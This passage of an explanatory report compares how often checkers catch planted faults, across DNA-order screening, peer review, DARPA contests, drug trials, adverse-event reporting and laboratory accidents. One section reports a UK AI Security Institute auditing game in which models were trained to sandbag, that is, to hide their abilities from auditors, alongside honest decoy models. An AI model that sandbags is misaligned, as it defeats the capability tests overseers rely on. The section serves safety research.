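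The question matters for regulation because US policy long relied on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, describes April 2024 rules that made screening a condition of federal research money. A presidential order of May 2025 told agencies to revise or replace those rules, and the White House issued the replacement on 5 November 2026. Under the new policy, NIST will test suppliers and their screening tools with simulated attacks instead of relying on the companies' own assurances, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026). The policy adopts Esvelt's method, whether or not his experiment prompted the change.

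The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and binds only buyers who receive federal life-science funding. A supplier that sells only to private customers can ignore it unless Congress passes one of the pending bills. Sentinel Bio, which funds work on biological security, wants 90% of suppliers across the industry to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests by 2030 (*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, 2026). In Esvelt's test, two of 38 suppliers (5%) held back.

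### AI models that hide their abilities

Developers and governments test AI models for dangerous abilities, such as skill at cyberattacks, before deciding how to release them. The tests fail if a model hides its abilities, which researchers call sandbagging. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest at the UK AI Security Institute to see whether auditors could detect sandbagging.

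A "red team" of three or four people prepared five models. They trained two to do worse on certain tests than they could, and left the other three honest but gave some of them odd habits, such as switching languages, to confuse the auditors. The auditors, a "blue team" of similar size, knew the rules but not which models were which. They had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal workings. They identified one of the two models trained to underperform and wrongly accused all three honest ones, so they judged one model in five correctly, compared with an average of 2.5 for coin tosses.

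The auditors then received another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models themselves. They identified the sandbagger they had missed, but still got only two of the five models right. The extra access was more useful than this score suggests, because training on a single correct worked example brought out the full ability of every sandbagging model. The training sometimes improved the honest models too, so it worked better for removing sandbagging than for detecting it. Removing it may be enough for someone who needs to know how dangerous a model is.

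Taylor and colleagues point out that ten models, including those from an easier practice round, and one team of auditors are too few to establish a catch rate. The experiment also tested only one kind of fault, in which the red team deliberately trained models to underperform, as a dishonest developer might. A model that learned to hide its abilities without anyone intending it might be easier to catch, for example because it reasons about the plan where auditors can read it, or harder, because it adapts to their methods.

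The contest followed one that Samuel Marks and colleagues ran in 2025, in which teams searched for a hidden objective that researchers had trained into a model. That game had no honest decoys designed to mislead the auditors. If Taylor and colleagues had also left out decoys, their auditors would have had a catch rate of one in two, or higher with more access, and nobody would have learned that the auditors were suspicious of everything. Bruce Schneier made the same point about Anthropic's flaw-finding figures when he asked how often its model had flagged sound code.

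### Why the rates differ so much

| Test | Who checked | Planted faults caught |
|---|---|---|
| Godlee and colleagues | Single journal reviewers | 25% on average |
| Schroter and colleagues | Single journal reviewers | 29–33% on average |
| Linux board | Kernel maintainers | 3 of 3 |
| DARPA, 2024 semifinal | All competing systems together | 37% |
| DARPA, 2025 final | Seven systems together | 86% |
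| Esvelt | 38 DNA suppliers | 5% of suppliers held back |
| NIST dataset | Single screening tools | Over 95% |
| Taylor and colleagues | One team, before training access | 1 of 2, with three false alarms |

Some of the spread comes from how researchers count. The BMJ figures are for a single reviewer, while DARPA counted a flaw as found if any of seven systems found it. The BMJ's reviewers would score very well if counted DARPA's way, because an error that only one reviewer in a hundred can see has a 98.5% chance of turning up in at least one of 418 reviews. But a journal doesn't send a paper to 418 people, and OpenSSL had one full-time worker when Heartbleed came to light. The number that matters for the claim that a community is testing carefully is how many people actually examine a given product.

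Motivation explains more. DARPA's teams were competing for millions of dollars. The BMJ's reviewers had little to gain from finding a sixth error once they had made up their minds about the paper. DNA suppliers had a reason not to look too hard, because refusing an order means losing a sale. NTI notes that the White House acknowledges in its policy that responsible firms have had to compete with firms that skip safeguards.

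How many faults checkers find also depends on whether somebody designed the faults to escape them. The tools caught nearly all of NIST's sequences, which came from a list of known dangers. Esvelt's team and the institute's red team tried to get past the checkers and mostly succeeded. This should worry anyone who relies on a community to catch sabotage or deliberate misuse, though it is weaker evidence about honest mistakes. Linux is the exception, because its reviewers caught the saboteurs and missed many honest errors. But those saboteurs were not very good, and Jia Tan, who spent more than two years earning trust before hiding a back door in xz, is a better guide to what a serious attacker would do.

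Time and access affect the catch rate less consistently. Permission to train the models helped the auditors more than their first 160 hours did. Most of DARPA's teams spent less than a quarter of their language-model budget, so they probably would not have found many of the flaws they missed if they had been given more money. The BMJ's training courses also had little effect. To catch more faults, it is probably better to fund a different kind of access or tool before funding more of the same effort.

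In the invented example, 30% of problems were found, reported and acted on in time. That share drops to about 15% if the chance of finding a problem, the second of the four conditions, is about 30%, as it was for a single BMJ reviewer. It rises to 43% if the chance is DARPA's 86%. An outsider who hears that experts are checking carefully therefore needs to know which of these situations the experts are in.

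Catch rates also change over time. The rate in DARPA's competition rose from 37% to 86% in a year, partly because the organisers dropped the semifinal's tight limits on computing and partly because the systems improved. Sentinel Bio warns that AI agents may make many current screening methods inadequate unless suppliers update them, so a supplier's catch rate could fall even if its staff work exactly as before.

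## Can small tests show what goes wrong at scale? The record of medicines

A planted-fault test always contains a fault for the checkers to find, but a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 may not occur in a drug trial at all, however carefully the doctors watch. The number of patients therefore limits the catch rate.

### The rule of three

Doctors and regulators estimate this limit with the rule of three. If none of n patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug monitoring, traces the rule in medical journals back to 1975.

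The rule comes from the same arithmetic as the 200 independent testers. If the true rate is p, the chance that none of n patients has the side effect is (1 − p)^n, or roughly e^(−pn). This falls to 5% when pn is about 3. Any rate above 3/n would have produced at least one case more than 95% of the time, so statisticians treat 3/n as the upper limit. If 3,000 people take a drug in a trial and none has the side effect, the true rate could therefore still be 1 in 1,000.

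Now suppose the true rate is 1 in 10,000. The chance that the side effect appears at all among 3,000 patients is

1 − 0.9999^3,000 ≈ 26%

If a drug causes a side effect in 1 in 10,000 people, a trial of 3,000 people has about a 26% chance of including at least one case. The chance of detecting the side effect is lower, because doctors may put a single case down to bad luck, and the chance of two or more cases is under 4%. If 20 million people later take the drug, about 2,000 of them will suffer the side effect.

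The table gives the chance of seeing at least one case at the largest usual size of each phase of testing.

| True rate | 100 patients (phase 1) | 300 patients (phase 2) | 3,000 patients (phase 3) | Cases among 20 million users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | 95% | Over 99.9% | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 26% | 95% | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 3% | 26% | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 3% | 200 |

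Only patients who take the drug count toward the limit, so if half of a 3,000-patient trial receives a placebo, the limit rises to 1 in 500. The rule also applies to groups within a trial. If only 60 of the patients taking the drug are over 80, a rate of 1 in 20 remains possible for people of that age.

The rule assumes that doctors would recognise every case and that the harm would appear before the trial ended. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical research, therefore tells readers who see "no serious adverse effects" in a report to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked and for how long.

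A drug's harm is hardest to recognize when many patients would suffer it anyway. Suppose 1% of patients have a heart attack in a year without the drug and 1.5% with it. A one-year trial with 1,500 patients on the drug and 1,500 on a placebo would be expected to see about 22 heart attacks in the drug group and 15 in the placebo group. Chance alone often produces a gap that large, so the trial would have only about a 23% chance of showing a statistically significant difference. It would need nearly 8,000 patients in each group for an 80% chance. Among 20 million users, the same difference in risk would mean 100,000 extra heart attacks a year.

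### When doctors' experience was the test

Before 1962, American companies could send out unapproved drugs, which made drug testing quite scattered. Thalidomide showed how badly this could go. The sedative went on sale in West Germany in the late 1950s and reached more than 40 countries, where doctors often recommended it for morning sickness. In September 1960 the William S. Merrell Company applied to sell it in the United States.

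The application went to Frances Kelsey, who had joined the FDA a month earlier. In her oral history for the FDA, she recalled that her supervisors expected "no problems with sleeping pills". If the agency did not object within 60 days, the drug would go on sale automatically. Kelsey and two colleagues objected repeatedly. The company had sent in about thirty doctors' reports, most of which she considered testimonials rather than studies.

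Early in 1961 Frances Kelsey, who was reviewing thalidomide for the FDA, read a letter in the BMJ about patients who had developed a painful tingling in their arms and feet after taking the drug for a long time. She reasoned that if a few months of the drug could damage an adult's nerves, nine months might harm an unborn child. Merrell had studied its use only late in pregnancy. Joseph Murray, who handled Merrell's application, pointed out how many people had used the drug and told her, "Had there been any problems with this they would have been observed."

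Murray was relying on diffuse testing, and he was wrong. German doctors had already noticed a rise in a rare birth defect in which hands and feet grow directly from the shoulders and hips, but they had not connected it with the drug. Tantibanchachai's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how the paediatrician Widukind Lenz made the connection in November 1961. About 20% of the mothers of affected babies reported taking thalidomide when he sent the parents a general questionnaire, and half did when he asked about the drug by name.

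Another German investigator, H. Weicker, had come close to finding the cause. He asked American hospitals whether they had seen the defect, and only one centre, in Merrell's home city of Cincinnati, had cases. Weicker believed that thalidomide was on sale throughout the United States, so he concluded that it could not be the cause. His reasoning was sound, but far fewer Americans had taken the drug than he assumed.

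Thalidomide had reached many Americans, though not through pharmacies. Merrell had given more than 2.5 million tablets to over 1,200 doctors, who passed them on to about 20,000 patients, at least 207 of them pregnant. The company called this an investigation, but it had given the FDA a list of only thirty or forty investigators. The agency learned the real number in April 1962, after Merrell had withdrawn its application. According to Kelsey, the doctors not on the list had heard that approval was near and that they "need not bother much about keeping records". Some doctors got no warning about birth defects until February or March 1962, though the German firm had withdrawn the drug the previous November. Many patients did not know that the drug was experimental.

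The FDA eventually found 17 affected births in the United States. Tantibanchachai attributes all of them to Merrell's distribution, but Kelsey recalled that ten resulted from it and the rest from tablets obtained abroad. She thought there were probably a few more, since doctors had handed out the tablets casually. Nobody knows how many pregnancies ended early because of the drug.

Enough pregnant women took thalidomide to reveal the harm. Even if it had harmed only one in twenty of the 207 women, the chance of at least one affected baby would have been over 99.9%, and ten were born. But the doctors kept poor records, and nobody was responsible for comparing them. One of Merrell's investigators had delivered deformed babies. So when Theodore Klumpp told Congress in June 1962 that clinicians' findings should suffice, more than a thousand American doctors had recently tried thalidomide on patients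 without discovering that it caused birth defects.

Worldwide, thalidomide injured more than 10,000 babies. The United States had few cases because Kelsey demanded evidence that the drug was safe instead of waiting for evidence that it was not. She admitted that the birth defects surprised her and that her objections had been largely theoretical. The refusal depended partly on who happened to review the application. Helen Taussig, the American cardiologist who brought the evidence back from Germany, was convinced that the US system would ordinarily have let the drug through.

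Doctors' experience was also a poor guide to whether drugs worked. The 1962 law required the FDA to reassess every drug it had approved since 1938 on safety grounds alone. The FDA's *Celebrating 50 Years of Drug Regulations* describes how thirty panels of six experts assessed about 3,400 products between 1966 and 1969 and judged only 12% effective for everything their makers claimed. After further trials and hearings, the FDA concluded that about a third of the drugs approved between 1938 and 1962 were ineffective, including some that had been on sale for more than twenty years.

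Individual doctors could hardly have noticed. Suppose 60% of patients with some illness recover without treatment, and a good drug raises this to 75%. A doctor who gives the good drug to 20 patients will see about 15 recover. But if many doctors give a worthless drug to 20 patients each, about one doctor in eight will also see 15 or more recover, and will sincerely recommend it.

Getting a drug off the market took far longer than keeping one out. The FDA's page on its review, *Drug Efficacy Study Implementation (DESI)*, lists a final decision dated 27 May 2026 on a group of hormone tablets, sixty years after the review began. A few cases remain open, and the FDA lets companies keep selling those drugs in the meantime.

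### What trials before sale can catch

Most drugs that enter phase 1 today never go on sale, some because they harm patients and others because they do nothing useful. Each phase tests more people than the last, so that the most common harms show up while few people are exposed.

An extreme example came in March 2006, when the German company TeGenero first gave a drug called TGN1412 to people, at a research unit in Northwick Park Hospital in London. The drug was an antibody that stimulated immune cells, and the company hoped to use it against leukaemia and rheumatoid arthritis. Six healthy men received a dose 500 times smaller than one that monkeys had tolerated, and two others received a placebo. Within about 90 minutes, all six men given the drug were ill. Their immune systems had released large amounts of signalling chemicals, and their organs began to fail. All six survived after intensive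 care, some with lasting injuries. TeGenero never gave the drug to anyone else.

The animal tests had missed the danger, as they had with thalidomide, which animals absorbed poorly and seemed to tolerate in large doses. The trial confined the harm to six people, but the staff gave the doses about ten minutes apart, so the last man received his before the first had any symptoms. If they had waited a day after the first dose, they would probably have injured only one person. A British government inquiry later recommended such gaps for the riskiest new drugs.

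A trial with six volunteers is enough to reveal a harm that affects everyone who takes the drug, and it has a 98% chance of revealing one that affects half of them. For a harm that affects one in ten, the chance falls to 47%. A first trial of this size therefore protects the public against catastrophic harms that affect nearly everyone, but researchers have to find less common harms in later phases.

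This protection seems to have kept out or delayed useful drugs as well as worthless ones. Tantibanchachai reports that the FDA approved an average of 46.2 new drugs a year before the 1962 law and 15.7 a year in the following decade. Some of the lost drugs would have been useless. But if a third of the earlier drugs were ineffective, about 31 a year still worked, twice as many as the agency approved afterwards. This comparison is rough, since the law was not the only thing that changed in those years.

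### What appears after approval

Most of the main trials behind FDA approvals have fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less, according to The Hospitalist. Even if 1,000 patients all take the drug and none suffers a particular harm, the rule of three implies that the harm could still affect about 1 patient in 330. Six months of follow-up is also too short to show much about a drug that patients will take for years.

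In a 2017 study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues followed the 222 new drugs that the FDA approved between 2001 and 2010, for a median of 11.7 years. *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds* (Brennan, 2017) reports that 32% of the drugs had a safety event after approval. The 123 events were 61 boxed warnings (the most prominent kind on a US drug label), 59 FDA safety communications and three withdrawals. Events were more frequent among drugs that the FDA approved close to its own deadline and those with accelerated approval, which lets a company sell a promising drug on preliminary evidence.

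Only three of the 222 drugs, or 1.4%, left the market for safety reasons. For the rest of the roughly one-third with safety problems, the FDA decided that patients were better off with the drug and a clearer warning. So the trials before approval were fairly reliable for deciding whether a drug should be on sale, but much less reliable for identifying its risks.

*From preclinical promise to regulatory reality*, a review of treatments for acute injuries, cites an earlier study in which only half of new boxed warnings appeared within seven years of a drug's launch. In that study, the estimated chance that a drug would receive such a warning or leave the market within 25 years was 20%.

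Cancer drugs with accelerated approval have a worse record when all safety actions are counted. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval*, a study from January 2026, covers the 52 new cancer drugs that received such approval between 2011 and 2020. The FDA later took safety action on 36 (69%), at a median of 2.2 years after approval. Most of these actions added an ordinary warning to the label, which Downing's team did not count, so the 69% isn't comparable with the 32%. Six drugs received new boxed warnings, and two left the market for safety reasons. For patients with advanced cancer, earlier access may still be worth the added uncertainty.

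The FDA's recent move from two main trials to one could have a similar effect on other drugs. Suppose a company used to run two trials with 1,500 people taking the drug in each, and now runs only one. If no one taking the drug has a particular side effect, the highest rate still possible doubles from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 500. A larger single trial would avoid this, but it would use up much of the saving.

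### Vioxx

Merck sold the painkiller Vioxx from May 1999 until it withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004, according to the FDA's *Vioxx (rofecoxib)* (2004). An advisory committee had considered the drug before approval, and the safety data covered about 5,000 patients who had taken it. The FDA later told Congress that these data "did not show an increased risk of heart attack or stroke".

That assurance was weaker than it seemed. According to Pink Sheet's *Vioxx Cardiovascular Safety Raised Concerns During Original NDA Review*, the agency's medical reviewers had written that they could draw few conclusions from such a small number of heart problems in patients who had taken different doses for different lengths of time, and they wanted more studies. David Graham, a scientist in the FDA's drug safety office, said in *Testimony of David J. Graham, MD, MPH, November 18, 2004* that one of Merck's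 pre-approval studies had found nearly seven times as many heart attacks with a low dose. Both accounts may be right, because a sevenfold difference can come from a handful of patients and disappear in a larger total.

A much clearer signal came in November 2000 from VIGOR, a Merck trial of the drug's effects on the digestive system. Patients on a high dose had five times the heart attack risk of those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck argued that naproxen protected the heart, and VIGOR could not settle this because it compared only the two drugs. A 2002 study found no such effect. About 18 months after VIGOR, the FDA added the heart attack risk to the label, but outside the warnings section. Graham said this did not change how often doctors prescribed the high dose.

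Merck was also running a longer trial, APPROVe, which compared Vioxx with a placebo. According to the FDA, the independent board monitoring the trial did not stop it earlier because the results for the first 18 months showed no added risk. The extra heart attacks and strokes appeared only after that. A six-month trial would have missed them even with a million patients. Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug three years and ten months after VIGOR.

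A heart attack caused by Vioxx looks like any other, so researchers estimate the number of people injured by multiplying the estimated increase in risk by the usual rate and the number of users. Using a study of patients of the health insurer Kaiser Permanente, Graham and colleagues estimated nearly 28,000 extra heart attacks and sudden deaths. With the higher risks from Merck's two trials, Graham estimated 88,000 to 139,000, and thought that 30 to 40% of these people had probably died. The Los Angeles Times (2004) calculated that this meant 26,000 to 55,600 deaths and noted that Graham's FDA superior disputed his estimates at the hearing. FDAnews' *Up To 140,000 Serious Vioxx Cases Found by Controversial Graham Study* reported that the upper estimate was 140,000 cases of serious heart disease when The Lancet published the study. The highest estimate is five times the lowest, so the size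 of the harm remains very uncertain, though even the lowest estimate is large.

Graham blamed the way the FDA was organised. The office that had approved a drug also decided what to do about later evidence against it, so it had to admit its own mistake before it could act. His own office could only try to persuade it. He also objected that officials wanted to be 95% certain a drug was dangerous before they acted. In the invented heart attack trial, that standard would miss a real danger about three times in four. Graham was in a bitter dispute with his managers, one of whom had called his study "a scientific rumor" eight days before the withdrawal, so his account of their motives needs some caution. But his argument about certainty doesn't depend on those motives. A company must prove that a drug works before selling it, but once the drug is on sale, requiring equally strict proof of danger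 favours keeping it on the market over protecting patients.

### Reports that never arrive

After a medicine is approved, regulators rely heavily on doctors, nurses and patients to report suspected side effects, but most cases go unreported. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in which researchers had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported to the official system. The median share missing was 94%, and in the middle half of the studies it ranged from 82% to 98%.

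Most serious side effects also went unreported. In general practice, the median share unreported fell from 95% for all side effects to 80% for the more serious ones, but in hospitals it was 95% for serious cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. The national system had received reports of only 4% of 674 episodes.

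These figures make it very hard to estimate the number of cases from the number of reports. If a regulator receives 60 reports and 94% of cases go unreported, there were about 1,000 cases. If 82% go unreported, there were about 330, and if 98% do, there were 3,000. Anyone who counts reports of laboratory accidents faces the same difficulty. The reports are still useful, and *Barriers to Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting Among Physicians, Nurses, and Pharmacists* points out that many discoveries still begin when one clinician decides that an event is worth reporting.

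Trials can also leave a false record. *Why are there deadly drugs?* cites a survey of six leading medical journals in which 27% of articles on randomised trials gave no information about severe side effects. Some trials are never published at all. Researchers could measure how many for antidepressants because companies must give the FDA all their phase 2 and phase 3 results when they apply for approval. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) compared 74 of these trials with the published articles. The FDA considered 38 of them positive, and 37 of those appeared in journals. Of the 36 with negative or doubtful results, 22 never appeared and 11 appeared in a form that made them look positive. As a result, 94% of the published trials looked positive, while the FDA considered only 51% of all 74 positive. The published results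 also exaggerated the drugs' average benefit by 32%.

The FDA receives a company's plans before a trial starts, so the company cannot later hide the trial from the agency. Doctors and independent researchers, however, saw only what companies and journals had chosen to publish.

The record has since improved. Researchers now have to register trials publicly before starting them, a practice that other fields could copy, and a 2007 US law requires companies to post results. An update of the antidepressant study, by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), examined 30 trials of four drugs that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013. Journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%, compared with 11% for the older drugs on a revised count. They also exaggerated the newer drugs' benefit half as much. But the 2022 study did not cover side effects, and Turner and colleagues describe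 enforcement of the 2007 law as lax, with more than $5 billion in fines uncollected.

One of the four drugs, vilazodone, had seven trials. The two that succeeded were published in journals, and the five that failed were not. If a drug has no effect, each trial still has about a 2.5% chance of wrongly showing a benefit. The chance of two successes in two trials would then be about 1 in 1,600. The chance of two or more in seven trials is about 1 in 80, which is still good evidence that the drug works, but the chance is twenty times higher than the published trials alone suggest. The number of trials matters even more when one success is enough, since a useless drug with seven trials has about a 16% chance of at least one. The FDA can allow for this because it sees the failed trials.

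### Matching the follow-up to the harm

Trials before approval are good at revealing harms in the kinds of people who take part, unless the harms are rare, slow to appear or easily mistaken for ordinary illness. They are unreliable for those harms and for harms to people whom researchers leave out, such as pregnant women. No single kind of follow-up covers all of these.

Doctors' reports are good for detecting rare and striking reactions. If a drug harms 2,000 users and doctors report 6% of the cases, the regulator receives about 120 reports, plenty to raise the alarm. But such reports are unlikely to reveal extra heart attacks, because few doctors would think to blame a painkiller. Finding those requires comparing large groups of people, as Graham did with insurance records over nearly three years, or keeping a placebo trial running long after approval, as Merck did. Detecting harm to unborn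 children requires recording which women took the drug and what happened to their babies. Merrell's doctors had the patients for such a study but did not have these records.

The speed of the launch also matters. If doctors closely follow the first 30,000 users before millions more take a new drug, they have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that strikes 1 in 10,000. On average, three of those users would be injured. This works only for harms that appear quickly, and it delays the benefits for everyone else. It also requires someone who can slow sales as soon as a warning comes, which nobody did for Vioxx.

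## Do scientists report their own accidents? The record of gain-of-function research

Doctors leave most drug side effects unreported, even though the harm usually comes from somebody else's product. Scientists who report a laboratory accident may have to describe their own carelessness, and the report may close their laboratory. In research on dangerous pathogens, the third of the four conditions therefore depends on people who have good reasons to keep quiet and who sometimes don't realise that an accident has happened.

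### Two statements in one month

In June and July 2014 the US government disclosed accidents with anthrax and bird flu at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), and the discovery of forgotten smallpox vials on the campus of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research. On 14 July a group of scientists and public health experts, the Cambridge Working Group, wrote that these incidents were a reminder of "the fallibility of even the most secure laboratories". They asked scientists to curtail experiments that create potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks, the benefits and the safer alternatives.

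Scientists for Science responded within weeks. They expressed confidence that the work was safe, and argued that risk-benefit analysis is unreliable because the work's benefits are often unexpected and slow to arrive. They thought the best protection was well-run laboratories with well-trained staff, rather than limits on the kinds of experiment.

Scientists for Science pointed to the money, engineering and training that go into secure laboratories, but an outsider can't calculate an accident rate from these. The Cambridge group gave a weekly count of accidents but not the amount of laboratory work behind it, so an outsider couldn't calculate a rate from that either. Within months, scientists on each side of the dispute had tried to calculate the risk.

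### Once in 10,000 years or once in 33 billion

Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist then at Harvard and a founder of the Cambridge group, published an estimate with the health security expert Thomas Inglesby in December 2014. They used reports to the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates work with a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. Laboratories at biosafety level 3 had reported four infections among their staff in 2,044 laboratory-years (one laboratory working for one year is one laboratory-year):

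4 / 2,044 ≈ 0.2% a year

Lipsitch and Inglesby then estimated a 5% to 60% chance that one infection with a new, easily transmitted flu virus would start a pandemic. Multiplying this by the chance of an infection per laboratory-year gives a risk of about 0.01% to 0.1%, or one pandemic in every 1,000 to 10,000 laboratory-years. Ten laboratories working for ten years would together have a 1% to 10% chance of starting one. Assuming that the virus would kill between 1% and 60% of the people who caught it, Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated an average of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths per laboratory-year, although almost every year would have none.

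Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, had created one of the bird flu viruses in dispute. In a reply the following month, he calculated that work like his would start a pandemic less than once in 33 billion years. The two estimates differ by a factor of at least three million, though both were based on laboratory records.

Some of the gap comes from disagreement over which infections to count. Fouchier objected to applying the rate to his work because none of the infections in the US reports involved a virus. But by the rule of three, zero viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.15% per laboratory-year. The actual limit is higher because only some of those laboratories handled viruses.

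Most of the gap comes from the extra precautions in Rotterdam. Staff there handled the virus in sealed cabinets and had vaccinations against its parent strain, and anyone exposed would have received antiviral drugs and gone into isolation. Fouchier lowered his estimate of the risk for each precaution, which is right if they fail independently. Suppose a laboratory has six precautions that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, one accident in a million gets past all six. But if one accident in a hundred has a cause that bypasses every precaution at once, about 1% get through, ten thousand times as many.

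Accidents of that kind do happen. In several of the cases below, staff handled a pathogen outside the secure area where the precautions applied, because they believed it was dead or did not know it was in the sample. Fouchier's laboratory was probably much safer than average, so a rate that covers laboratories of all kinds may overstate its risk. But a figure that leaves almost no room for an unforeseen mistake is still hard to believe.

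The top of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range is also doubtful. It assumes a virus that spreads easily among people would stay as lethal as the H5N1 that people occasionally catch from birds. The Congressional Research Service puts the fatality rate among those cases at about 60%. Doctors probably miss many mild cases, and a virus may become less deadly as it adapts to spreading between people.

NIH later paid the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to assess the risks independently. Gryphon's analysts could compare one kind of experiment with another. But they found that too little was known about human error in biological laboratories to predict how often accidents would cause infections, and nobody had collected the numbers that the dispute was about.

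### Who noticed the accidents

In June 2014, staff in a high-security CDC laboratory treated anthrax bacteria to kill them, saw no growth on their test plates after 24 hours, and passed the material to colleagues in less secure laboratories. Eight days after the treatment, someone noticed bacteria growing on plates that had stayed in the incubator longer than planned. Dozens of people may have been exposed, but nobody fell ill.

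Early that year, another CDC laboratory had contaminated a mild bird flu strain with the much more dangerous H5N1 and sent it to a government poultry laboratory. The poultry researchers discovered the mistake when their chickens died, and told the CDC laboratory on 23 May. The CDC laboratory's staff took more than six weeks to tell the CDC's leaders.

Scientists found the smallpox vials, which dated from the 1950s, on 1 July while clearing out a storage room. An international agreement allowed only two laboratories in the world to hold the virus. The following year a company in Maryland found live anthrax in a sample that an Army laboratory in Utah had sent as dead. The Army had been making the same mistake for more than a decade, and its shipments had gone to nearly 200 laboratories.

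Two accidents in China did more harm. In 2004 a graduate student at a virology institute in Beijing caught SARS, apparently because colleagues had wrongly thought some virus was inactive and taken it out of the secure laboratory. Doctors recognised the outbreak only after a nurse who had cared for her also fell ill. Nine people caught the disease, and the student's mother died.

In July and August 2019, an animal vaccine factory in Lanzhou used expired disinfectant on its waste gas, and the wind carried live *Brucella* bacteria to its neighbours. Brucellosis causes long-lasting fever and joint pain but rarely passes between people. The outbreak became known that November, when students at a nearby veterinary institute tested positive. City officials reported 3,245 infections in September 2020, and later counts exceeded 10,000.

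| Accident | Who noticed | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing SARS, 2004 | Doctors, after a nurse fell ill | About four weeks from the first illness |
| CDC anthrax, 2014 | The laboratory's own staff | Eight days |
| CDC bird flu, 2014 | The laboratory that received the sample | About four months |
| NIH smallpox vials, 2014 | Staff clearing a storage room | About 60 years |
| US Army anthrax, 2015 | A company that received a sample | More than ten years |
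| Lanzhou *Brucella*, 2019 | Infected students next door | About four months |

The CDC anthrax case is the only one in which the people who caused the accident also discovered it. These cases are not a fair sample, because accidents that staff notice and contain at once rarely become famous. Even so, none of these laboratories kept quiet about an accident its scientists had known of from the start. Usually the scientists didn't know, and a duty to report doesn't help with that. In the bird flu case staff did know, but the news took six weeks to reach the top of their organisation.

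### What the counts contain

US laboratories that work with select agents must report any theft, loss or release. Between 2004 and 2010 they made 727 reports, 639 of them about possible releases. Eleven people were infected, and none of them died or infected anyone else. This is some of the best evidence for the position of Scientists for Science, because reporting was compulsory and the record covers seven years.

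The number of reports from American laboratories rose from 16 in 2004 to 269 in 2010. Much of the increase probably came from people learning what they had to report, which would mean the early figures missed most incidents. An outsider who saw only the rising count could have mistaken better reporting for declining safety.

Robert Pike's 1976 review collected 3,921 laboratory infections from around the world and could connect fewer than a fifth of them to a known accident, such as a spill, cut or bite. If that proportion still holds, a system that relies on workers reporting accidents will miss four infections in five. Regular blood tests and medical checks on staff would catch more of them. Pike had no record of how many people had worked in those laboratories, so his total can't be used to calculate an infection rate.

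A more recent review by Stuart Blacksell and colleagues, published in 2024, found published accounts of 309 infected laboratory workers and 16 escapes of pathogens between 2000 and 2021. That is about 14 infections a year worldwide. This is a minimum, because it leaves out unpublished infections. Journals publish unusual cases, and a laboratory gains little by writing up an ordinary one.

One of the largest suspected releases was never officially acknowledged. In 1977 an influenza strain spread around the world, and genetic comparisons showed that it was almost identical to strains from the early 1950s. That would be very unlikely if it had kept circulating and mutating since then. Some blame a laboratory accident, but Michelle Rozo and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins University, argued in 2015 that a vaccine trial was a more likely source. Nobody has proved either explanation.

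### The origin of COVID-19

Nobody has established how the COVID-19 pandemic began either. In June 2023, US intelligence officials reported that four agencies and the National Intelligence Council thought natural infection from an animal more likely, with low confidence. The Department of Energy, with low confidence, and the FBI, with moderate confidence, favoured a laboratory-related cause. The CIA, previously undecided, also came to favour a laboratory-related cause in January 2025, with low confidence.

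A House subcommittee also split. Its majority concluded in December 2024 that the virus probably came from an accident in a laboratory or in research. The minority considered both a natural and a research-related origin plausible, according to the Congressional Research Service. In June 2025 the World Health Organization's expert group on the virus's origins found that the available evidence pointed towards an animal origin. It could not rule out a laboratory leak, because China had not provided information the group had requested, including details of safety at laboratories in Wuhan.

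How much the absence of an accident report tells us depends on how reliably laboratories report accidents. Suppose an outbreak is equally likely to have come from a laboratory or from nature, and no laboratory reports an accident. If laboratories report 95% of their accidents, the chance that one of them was responsible falls to about 5%. If they report 30%, it falls only to 41%. These figures are invented and are not evidence about the origin of COVID-19. But reliable reporting would have given investigators evidence for or against a laboratory origin, and an innocent laboratory could have used it to clear itself.

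The Wuhan Institute of Virology was also involved in a narrower dispute about reporting. Part of an NIH grant to EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit, paid for work on modified bat coronaviruses there. In October 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had not promptly reported a result that the grant required it to report immediately. EcoHealth replied that it had reported the result in 2018. They disagreed even though both had the paperwork. A later progress report was about two years late. NIH said that the viruses in question were too distantly related to the pandemic virus to have caused COVID-19.

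### When scientists held back

Scientists have a better record of pausing research they consider dangerous. The 1974 moratorium on recombinant DNA began with a letter from a committee under the biochemist Paul Berg, who had called off one of his experiments. About 150 people, mostly scientists, then met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed to match containment to the estimated danger of each experiment. NIH turned these principles into rules for its grantees in 1976, and NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) still calls those rules the basis of much of today's biosafety system.

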